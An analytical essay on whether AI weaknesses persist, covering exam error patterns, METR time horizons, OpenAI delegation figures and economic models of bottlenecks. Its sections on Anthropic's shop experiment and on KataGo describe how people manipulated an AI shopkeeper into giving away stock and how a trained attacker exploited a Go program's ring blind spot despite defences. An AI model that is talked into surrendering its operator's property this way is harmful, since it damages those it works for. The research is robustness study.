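If a model succeeded 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would succeed on all four tries at a question 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and on all 16 tries at a group 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The five best models averaged about 95.5% and 85.8%, so their errors cluster, and a model that has failed a question once is likely to fail it again.

Errors cluster much less within a group. If the four questions in a group were independent, an "all four" score of 95.5% would give about 83% for the group (0.955⁴), close to the actual 85.8%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on only one question, whereas a model that couldn't count should fail all four counting questions in a group.

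Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one group of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions drew only 11 wrong answers in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four followed the same logic and had clear answers, so the models were confused by something that the people checking did not regard as a real difference. Mitchell's argument about poor generalisation predicts this kind of failure. It also makes forecasting harder, since "models will fail at spatial questions" would have been wrong for most of the questions in the group.

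Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came from about 11 questions that it got wrong repeatedly, so "unreliable" may be the wrong word for it. On average, it answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times, so there were hardly any that it answered correctly only some of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the four-out-of-four score came from questions a model always failed, and half came from questions it answered inconsistently.

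People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people, working with only pen and paper, answered one question from each group and got 90.8% right. Twelve of the models scored higher on a single try. The comparison is rough because the models also answered the other three questions in each group, but it gives no reason to think that leading models are worse than people at elementary questions overall. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat the questions. If human errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give a 21% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. People's errors surely cluster as well, so the true figure is probably higher, but without that figure nobody can say whether 92.4% is good or bad by human standards.

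However, people and models make very different kinds of errors. People did worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always get right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which are among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Of the 303 counting failures, 173 were near misses that were off by one or had a single wrong element. Another AI model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

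More reasoning barely helps with these errors. Turning Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning up from low to high raised its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. If the model miscounts the mugs when it first reads the picture, the reasoning that follows may rely on the wrong count.

### What selection does to the scores

Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that expose failures, so they kept a first question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied the same rule to the variations, but with seven models, for 28 tries in all. If each model had a 95% chance of answering a variation correctly on each try, the chance of at least one error would be 76% (1 − 0.95²⁸), so they would probably keep the variation. If the chance of a correct answer were 99.9%, they would keep it only about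 3% of the time.

The exam therefore leaves out most of the questions that models almost never get wrong, so models fail its questions much more often than they would fail everyday ones. The 73% for vision also depends on which questions the writers thought of and which were kept. Of the final questions, 58% include a picture.

GPT-6 Astra's results on two tests show how much the selection of questions matters. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, which Su and colleagues had also selected for being hard for models. On the vision groups in *Humanity's First Exam*, it scored 73.9% even when all 16 tries had to succeed. Neither figure measures its "real" ability to see. Comparing successive models on the same questions is a better way to find out whether a weakness is shrinking.

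Kelly and colleagues ran enough older models to make that possible.

| Older model | Newer model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 87.2% → 97.3% | 54.2% → 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.3% → 91.2% | 47.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.6% → 91.7% | 32.9% → 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon | 83.6% → 95.6% | 43.6% → 80.5% |

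The improvement from Gemini 3.1 Pro to its successor is probably exaggerated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models used to filter the exam's questions, so some questions were kept only because it happened to get them wrong. The other three older models were not used for filtering, and their successors still improved a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol came out only four months apart.

Vision is improving as well. On the exam's vision groups, GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 73.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, about twice Claude Fable 5.1's score. The vision questions may have exposed a lasting weakness, but they are no longer a good way to find one in the best model.

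### Letters and crossing lines

In 2024, leading models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" has two r's. Models receive text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so their input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Because these models all shared this design, letter counting looked like a good candidate for a lasting weakness.

It has mostly gone. *Humanity's First Exam* has no category just for counting letters, but its mathematical and rule-following groups include closely related work, such as reversing or editing strings of letters. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on these groups was 98.3%. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 came from just five small, fast models. (People slip too. Three out of four left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.)

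The underlying difficulty may still be there, since the models seem to compensate for it by working through the letters one at a time. With its reasoning set to low, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same groups fell from 98.3% to 57.2%, while the older GPT-6 Astra still scored 91.7% on its low setting. Anyone who used the low setting and switched to the newer model in November would have found it much less reliable at this work. This measured drop is better evidence for a shifting weakness than a reviewer's impression. However, the two low settings aren't equivalent. Across the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 tokens of reasoning on low, and GPT-6 Astra used 65. The newer model may have lost no ability and scored lower because it stopped checking its work.

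Models have made less progress on counting line crossings. In July 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi, Anh Totti Nguyen and co-authors tested four leading models on seven very simple visual tasks, including counting how many times two lines cross and judging whether two circles overlap. People should get nearly all of them right, but the models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

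Models still had trouble with the same kind of task two years and several generations later. GPT-5.5 scored zero on most of the kinds of puzzle that Zhang and colleagues used, which included following a rope through its crossings. Misjudged positions, directions and paths were also the largest cause of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and 16% of the failed cases involved partly hidden or overlapping objects. These tests used different pictures from the 2024 ones, and some were much harder, so the scores don't measure how much models have improved at counting crossings. But tracing and separating overlapping shapes stayed difficult while the same companies' models went from school mathematics to research problems.

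### Running a shop

Anthropic's Project Vend tracked a weakness in an ordinary business rather than on a test. In spring 2025 the company let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model made the mistakes that Toner described and also passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. The shop began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

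By December 2025 Anthropic had tried again with newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and a procedure that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. A second AI agent acted as its manager. The shop largely stopped having weeks when it lost money. Because Anthropic changed all of these together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. The company thought the added procedures had helped a great deal.

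The AI shopkeeper was still easy to talk into things. It favored a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. When The Wall Street Journal put a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation.

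Gullibility is therefore a better candidate for a lasting weakness than losing money. It also fits Toner's point about adversaries, since the journalists kept looking for arguments that would work. But the evidence covers only two rounds in 2025, with models that are now several generations old, and it lacks a human comparison. A new shop assistant might also have given up the PlayStation if a room full of reporters were trying to trick them, though it is hard to imagine one giving away almost the whole shop.

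### The flaw that better Go programs kept

An older kind of AI offers stronger evidence that a system can be superhuman and keep a serious flaw. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-authors trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Human amateurs could beat this attacker, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attacker let KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the co-authors, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

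KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and co-authors tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. The new attacker won 91% of games against the specially trained KataGo. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on the ring.

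Patching examples of the Go program's flaw did not teach it the general idea, which a human player understands after seeing it once. Go should have been an easy place to fix a weakness, because people knew precisely what the flaw was. The rules are also exact, a computer can score every game, and a program can practise as much as its developers can afford, so Go meets all of Karpathy's conditions for training.

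These programs are not language models, however. KataGo learned Go almost entirely by playing against itself, and such games rarely produce the ring. It can't read a warning about the trick, and it has no other knowledge that might help. A language model has learned from a far wider range of material and can often follow a new instruction immediately. The flaw also appears mainly when an opponent tries to exploit it, so KataGo remained superhuman in normal games throughout. The case is good evidence that a known weakness can survive several serious attempts at repair, but we can't infer much from it about how often this will happen to language models.

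### Telling a lasting weakness from a shifting one

Of the failures with a dated history, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are the clearest example of a weakness that models have overcome. Leading models can now also count letters when they take time to reason, and with some software they have nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. Difficulty with tracing and counting in cluttered pictures lasted from at least 2024 into the autumn of 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be the first model to come close to overcoming it. The weakness to the ring in Go remained after every repair that Tseng and colleagues tried, and the shopkeeper was still gullible after one round of improvements.

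There is little evidence of weaknesses that truly shift. In the best-measured case, GPT-6.2 Astra does worse at following rules on its low reasoning setting, and the deficit disappears when the user chooses a higher one.

A fair test would start with a written list of tasks, such as counting partly hidden objects, that are each broad enough to produce new questions. Counting the mugs in one particular picture would be too narrow, because a developer can train on that picture. Testers would write new questions for each model without first checking which ones models fail, and people would answer the same questions as many times as the models do. The software and reasoning settings would stay fixed in one run, and a second run would use each developer's best set-up.

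The number of questions also matters because it affects the margin of error. *Humanity's First Exam* has 48 questions on counting objects, and a score of 90% on 48 independent questions has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. With 400 questions, the margin is just under 3 points. One could reasonably call a weakness lasting if three successive leading models from each of two developers stayed below the human score by more than the margin of error.

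To detect shifting, testers would also need to make a new list each year. It would contain tasks that people find easy but the latest model fails, and testers would then give it to the old model.

| New model on the old list | New model on the new list | Old model on the new list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Either | Either | The weakness has lasted |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | People have found a weakness that was already there |
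| Passes | Fails | Passes | The weakness has shifted because the new model lost an ability |
| Passes | Passes | Either | No weakness found on either list |

This works only if the old model is still available, and companies withdraw models quickly. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose their questions in the summer of 2026. By the time they ran the exam that autumn, Google had retired the model and was sending requests for it to a newer one.

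## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement

Counting questions and grid puzzles have right answers, so the history of those weaknesses is a poor guide to work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Sceptics and optimists disagree most about that kind of work. Toner and Karpathy expect models to lag at it because it is hard to train for. Todd expects models to catch up within a few years because he thinks they are improving at it nearly as fast as at programming and mathematics.

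### What would count as carrying over

Skill carries over when practice at checkable tasks, such as repairing programs, also makes a model better at tasks that no automatic process can score, such as choosing a research question. A direct test would give extra programming practice to only one of two copies of a model, then have experts mark both copies' judgement without knowing which was which. The public evidence is mostly trends across released models, which can't isolate carry-over because developers also train models directly on judgement tasks, using experts' marking schemes. For a forecast, though, whether the gap is closing matters more than why judgement improves.

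Whether the gap between programming and judgement is growing depends on whether it is measured in task length or in months. Suppose a model can complete programming tasks that take a person 40 hours and judgement tasks that take two hours, and both lengths double every four months. Four months later they are 80 hours and four hours. The gap has grown from 38 hours to 76, but judgement is still about 17 months behind, because two hours takes that long to grow to 40. Todd forecasts a constant lag of this sort. In the table below, the length of programming tasks keeps doubling every four months and only the pace of judgement varies.

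| Judgement doubles every | Months until it reaches 40 hours | Programming to judgement, now | Programming to judgement, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 months | 17 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 8 months | 35 | 20 to 1 | 160 to 1 |

Even in the last row, where the gap widens, the model's judgement tasks become eight times longer in two years.

### How METR measures checkable work

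The best-known measure of progress on checkable tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

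p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

The numbers a and b set the height and steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 0.8. A model's chance of success at its 50% horizon still varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

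On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. By Faisal's account, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed longer tasks because the old set had become too easy for strong models, and since May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the old set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

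The doubling time also depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, for mostly the same models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily with each doubling of the length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and that there is no way to check this with the published data.

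None of this casts much doubt on rapid progress at checkable work, but METR acknowledges that this progress may be weak evidence about other work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

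METR has also looked at nine benchmarks in other fields, including science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving. The horizons differed widely but grew at broadly similar rates, which is consistent with a constant lag. This supports Todd's picture of parallel curves among checkable skills. But because these fields also have measurable results, the comparison doesn't show whether judgement follows the same pattern.

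### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

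A verdict of "not useful" covers both designs that needed one more revision and hopeless ones, so it doesn't show how far the models fell short. METR's staff also design evaluations for a living, and they might well have rejected a capable outsider's drafts too.

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Designing an evaluation largely means choosing a good measure of success, so the November result suggests that this difficulty persisted after new models came out over the summer. Two observations on different tasks can't show whether the difficulty was shrinking.

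### What OpenAI's staff hand over

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) published figures on tasks that the company's researchers delegate to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

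*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Checkability doesn't explain this difference well, because serving code can be tested for correctness and speed, whereas monitoring a training run requires noticing that a curve looks wrong. Perhaps monitoring follows a routine, while serving code has to fit into a large system with many unwritten constraints. A shortage of computing power is an unlikely explanation, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day.

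The rise since March may partly reflect what staff chose to delegate. In this invented example, every task takes a person three hours, but some come with clear instructions and others with vague ones.

| | Share of tasks that are clear | Success on clear tasks | Success on vague tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| October, same agents, clearer tasks | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
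| October, better agents, same mix | 26% | 83% | 33% | 46% |
| October, better agents, vaguer tasks | 10% | 83% | 33% | 38% |

In the second row, success doubles although the agents haven't improved, because staff have learned what to hand over. In the last row, the agents are as good as in the third, but staff trust them with vaguer work, so the total shows only part of the improvement. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, and that better choices about delegation could explain some of the gain. But an earlier OpenAI report with almost the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks, which would make the figures understate progress. Giving the October agents the March tasks, with the code restored to its March state, would show whether the figures overstate or understate the agents' progress.

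OpenAI's interviews bear more directly on judgement. Researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. Interviews are weak evidence of a trend, but the account of Codex's role is one of the few reports of an AI contributing ideas to the kind of open-ended research that sceptics expect to stay human for longest.

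### Naam's much shorter horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such records show that the famous charts are badly misleading. He compares two estimates of agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. One converts models' scores on ECI, an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The other uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. When he matches each company's models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

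Naam estimates that the best models had a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

Fitting METR's curve to the two bands of task length that OpenAI published gives a similar result. The calculation below uses the bands' geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task lengths.

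| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is fast, though slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If both trends continued, the horizon would reach a full working day at 50% success about nine months after October, and at 80% success in seven and a half years. The second date deserves little trust, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Still, two people could read the same records and expect very different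 futures, depending on how reliable they need an agent to be.

The two horizons that Naam compares differ in several ways, which makes the comparison unfair. METR removes tasks that turn out to be confusing or broken, and it bases most task lengths on successful attempts. Researchers at OpenAI delegate whatever they need done. If one request in five were impossible, or needed a decision that only a person could make, a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them unaided. An 80% horizon would then mostly measure how well people choose and word their requests. Naam knows of the objection about impossible tasks but still thinks the charts are wrong. The objection has less force at 50% success, where the gap is smaller, though GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is still 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's records imply.

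METR and OpenAI also base their task times on different people. METR times people who are new to each task, whom it compares to new employees or freelance contractors. Somebody who already knows the project would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced insider who works three times as fast as the people METR timed, which is a guess, a task that takes 40 hours by METR's measure would take 13 by OpenAI's, and the gap would fall from 18-fold to sixfold. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours also depends on converting an index into hours, in a range where METR's old tasks gave unreliable results.

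A person may need to step in when an agent misses a deadline by a minute, when it produces nonsense, or when it does exactly what its user asked for but the user has since changed their mind. Nobody has reported how often a human colleague would finish such a task without asking a question, but the rate would surely be below 100%.

These differences make the 33-fold ratio a poor estimate of how much benchmarks exaggerate a model's ability. But Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long an assignment one can hand over. Vague requests, missing context and shifting goals are much of what sceptics say models can't cope with, and the horizon on a benchmark that leaves them out will grow smoothly whether or not models are learning to cope. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including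 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of delegated tasks that would take four to eight hours. Both can be true, because the September definition covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't require the agent to succeed every time.

### The trends on Todd's side

Todd cites tests on which models are improving. The most relevant is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research. It contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. Todd reports steady, rapid improvement over three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He sees similar results in another Redwood test, where models comment on research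 notes about AI alignment.

This is compatible with the poor result in METR's update, because models can be below human level at scoring arguments and still be on course to reach it in 2028. METR (2026) had already used LMCA in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, so the philosophical arguments in the November update may well come from the same benchmark.

However, LMCA tests only part of conceptual reasoning. Once experts have scored the arguments, the task has an answer key, so developers can train models to predict such scores. LMCA also measures something closer to refereeing papers than to writing them, and spotting a flaw in somebody else's argument is easier than having a good idea.

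Todd cites a benchmark for experiment design called TastEval. The model gets a goal, such as adapting another model to a specific task, and plans experiments to reach it. A model with better taste finds experiments that need less computing power for the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026, about when AI research itself sped up. This is good evidence that models are getting better at pursuing a target efficiently. But TastEval supplies the target, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one, which METR saw Claude Mythos 5 struggle with.

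The legal trend comes from a benchmark that Harvey, a legal software company, built to test AI agents on whole, realistic assignments. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 completed none of them, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd takes the two figures from separate results pages, one labelled version 1, so the tasks or the marking may have changed in between.

A completion rate counts each task as a pass or a fail, so it can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task counts as complete only if 20 separate points are all correct, and a model's errors are independent. A model that gets each point right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of the tasks (0.8²⁰). At a little over 91%, it will complete 16%. Its error rate on single points has more than halved, which is a large improvement but less dramatic than the rise in completed tasks. The same arithmetic gives some support to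 Todd's optimism, since getting each point right 98% of the time would raise the completion rate to 67%. But that improvement would not help with legal judgement that no marking scheme captures, such as whether a client should settle.

Todd's market evidence is broader but harder to interpret. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. In January, Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later he described agents doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance used to do in weeks or months. The growth in spending suggests that customers find AI useful, but they may be paying for document searches and spreadsheets, which are the checkable parts of a job that also needs judgement.

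### Judging what is given and choosing what to do

Models are improving at some tasks that people used to call unverifiable, as well as at mathematics and programming. But the improvement is clearest where somebody supplies both the material and the goal, as in rating an argument, planning experiments towards a target or completing a legal assignment.

The evidence is much less encouraging when a model has to decide what is worth doing. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement. Both reports date from November 2026, so they establish a weakness but not whether or how fast it is shrinking. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is a reason to think it may be.

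A constant lag of a couple of years is a reasonable estimate for tasks like those in LMCA. Even there, the gap may be widening, because progress on checkable tasks has sped up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the several measures of AI ability it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before also comes from clearly defined tasks. If models now improve twice as fast at programming but at the old pace at scoring arguments, they could still match the experts on LMCA in 2028, but they would by then be further ahead in programming than Todd's two-year lag implies.

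Nobody yet has a series of results long enough to project when models will match good researchers at choosing research directions. A forecaster who expects this by 2028 is relying on carry-over from other skills, and one who expects models to be well behind in 2035 is relying on a handful of poor results from 2026. Those poor results justify expecting a longer lag than on LMCA, but not a permanent one.

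## Whether one weak task holds back the whole job

If models are still poor at choosing research directions in 2035, research might be moving many times faster than today or only slightly faster, depending largely on how that task combines with everything else researchers do.

### The speed limit

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours. AI learns to do 90% of it 100 times faster, and the person still has to do the other 10%. The AI's part now takes 0.9 hours and the person's part still takes ten, so the job takes 10.9 hours and runs 9.2 times faster. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share runs, then

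overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the person's ten hours, so speeding up the AI alone can't make the job more than ten times faster. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, but helping the person finish in half the time would raise it to 16.9. The firm can complete more jobs by hiring more people for the slow part, though output per person still can't exceed ten times the old level.

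Ethan Mollick's essay in One Useful Thing describes a study of Cochrane reviews, which assess the medical research on a question. In two days, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 reviews, about 12 years of work for one person, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but somebody still had to deal with them. If doing so took 1% of the original working time, it would add 30 working days to the AI's two, and the speed-up would fall from about 1,500 times to about 94.

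Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with an AI's weaknesses. Mollick points out that doctors have to recruit, dose and monitor real patients for clinical trials, and that American law requires people to review new drug applications. If AI produces ten times as many good drug candidates, the rate of approval becomes the limit. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones gives an older example. His computer can run a large statistical regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but nobody's understanding of economics has grown nearly as much.

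### Why gains can come suddenly

The same formula shows why a job can seem almost immune to AI until shortly before AI takes it over.

| Share of the job that runs 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the job only doubles its speed, while automating the last tenth makes it nearly 11 times faster again.

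Mollick calls that last tenth a "reverse salient", a term for a part of the front line that lags behind the rest. He borrows it from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the single technical or social problem that often stalled the development of electrical systems. Mollick's example is slide presentations. Models had been able to read sources and summarise them on a slide for over a year, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro became good enough at drawing pictures with legible text to produce each slide as a single image, which suddenly made it easy to create presentations in any style. In a talk published by Sana Labs, Mollick says that reasoning models fixed two weak spots at once, counting letters and Olympiad mathematics.

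AI companies concentrate on the weaknesses that hold their products back, so a weakness that blocks a lot of valuable work is less likely to last than one that blocks very little. Mollick suggests memory, real-time learning and acting in the physical world as possible next bottlenecks.

Mollick advises watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. This is hard because a second bottleneck often becomes visible only after the first is fixed. If the slow tenth of the job consists of two equal tasks, fixing one of them raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 16.8, still far below 100. Mollick expects many more jumps, and thinks each one so far has left new places where people are needed.

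### When one bad step spoils the result

A weak task can also ruin the work instead of delaying it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model of production, which multiplies the quality of every step to get the quality of the product. He named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the product works 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If one of those steps has only a 50% chance, the product works 46% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 50%.

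In AI work too, a weak step lowers the chance that the whole project succeeds. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at serving code. If the failures were independent, agents on a project that needed one task of each kind would complete both without help only about 20% of the time.

In this model, improving the weak step helps more when the other steps are better. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds nine percentage points to the whole job's success rate when the other nine steps are at 0.99, but only four when they are at 0.90. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied this lesson to workers, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

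Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands some steps to a machine can spend the time on the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the arithmetic. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Call that starting quality 1. If machines take over k tasks and do each with quality θ, output becomes

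θᵏ × [n / (n − k)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For a job with ten tasks, this gives:

| Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Output if the machines match the worker's old quality | Lowest machine quality at which output doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.77 |

In a job of ten tasks, a machine that does one task less than half as well as the worker did can still be worth using, because the worker can focus on the other nine and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output is lower with nine tasks automated than with five, because by then the worker does the remaining tasks so well that a machine no better than the earlier ones is a poor replacement. How much a firm gains from automating one task therefore depends on which others it has automated, and it may do best to adopt several tools at once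 even if the tools improve gradually. Wages can rise as long as people still do some of the tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up a job's "exposed" tasks overstate how many people AI will displace.

The 32-fold gain in the table is unrealistic because it assumes that quality keeps growing in proportion to time, and hardly any real task works that way. A step that already goes right 99% of the time has almost nothing to gain from more attention. The mechanism is more plausible for the examples in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, such as a lawyer's strategy or a manager's difficult negotiation, where extra hours may help.

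More output per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs either. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. The firm needs only one of them if customers want no more calculators than before, but it hires more workers if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

The number of remaining tasks also affects how much a firm will pay to automate the next one. Spending $10 million to automate one of 20 human tasks still leaves an employee to pay for the other 19, but spending the same amount on the only task left eliminates the whole wage. The article therefore treats truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, as more at risk than management consultants, who can already use AI for many parts of their work. A reader replied that under this model, white-collar workers will be "more and more valuable - until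 suddenly, you're not". That uncomfortable conclusion seems right, because the AI's last weak task is both what makes the employee valuable and what the firm has most reason to automate.

The weak step's position in the sequence also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a firm can let AI carry out a run of adjacent steps without human involvement. Suppose AI does ten steps and is poor at one. If the weak step is the last, a person takes over once and finishes the job. If it is the fifth, the person has to understand the work so far, do the step and hand the work back. A firm might then leave the fifth step to the AI and accept somewhat worse work, even though a person is the better choice for that step alone. The paper shows that assigning each step by comparative advantage can be a mistake for this kind of reason.

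### Where one success is enough

In work such as proofs, where one success completes the project, repeated attempts can make up for a lot of weakness. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. About one attempt in 1,000 will succeed, a rate far too low for drawing up a contract. But 5,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and nobody has to act on the failed ones.

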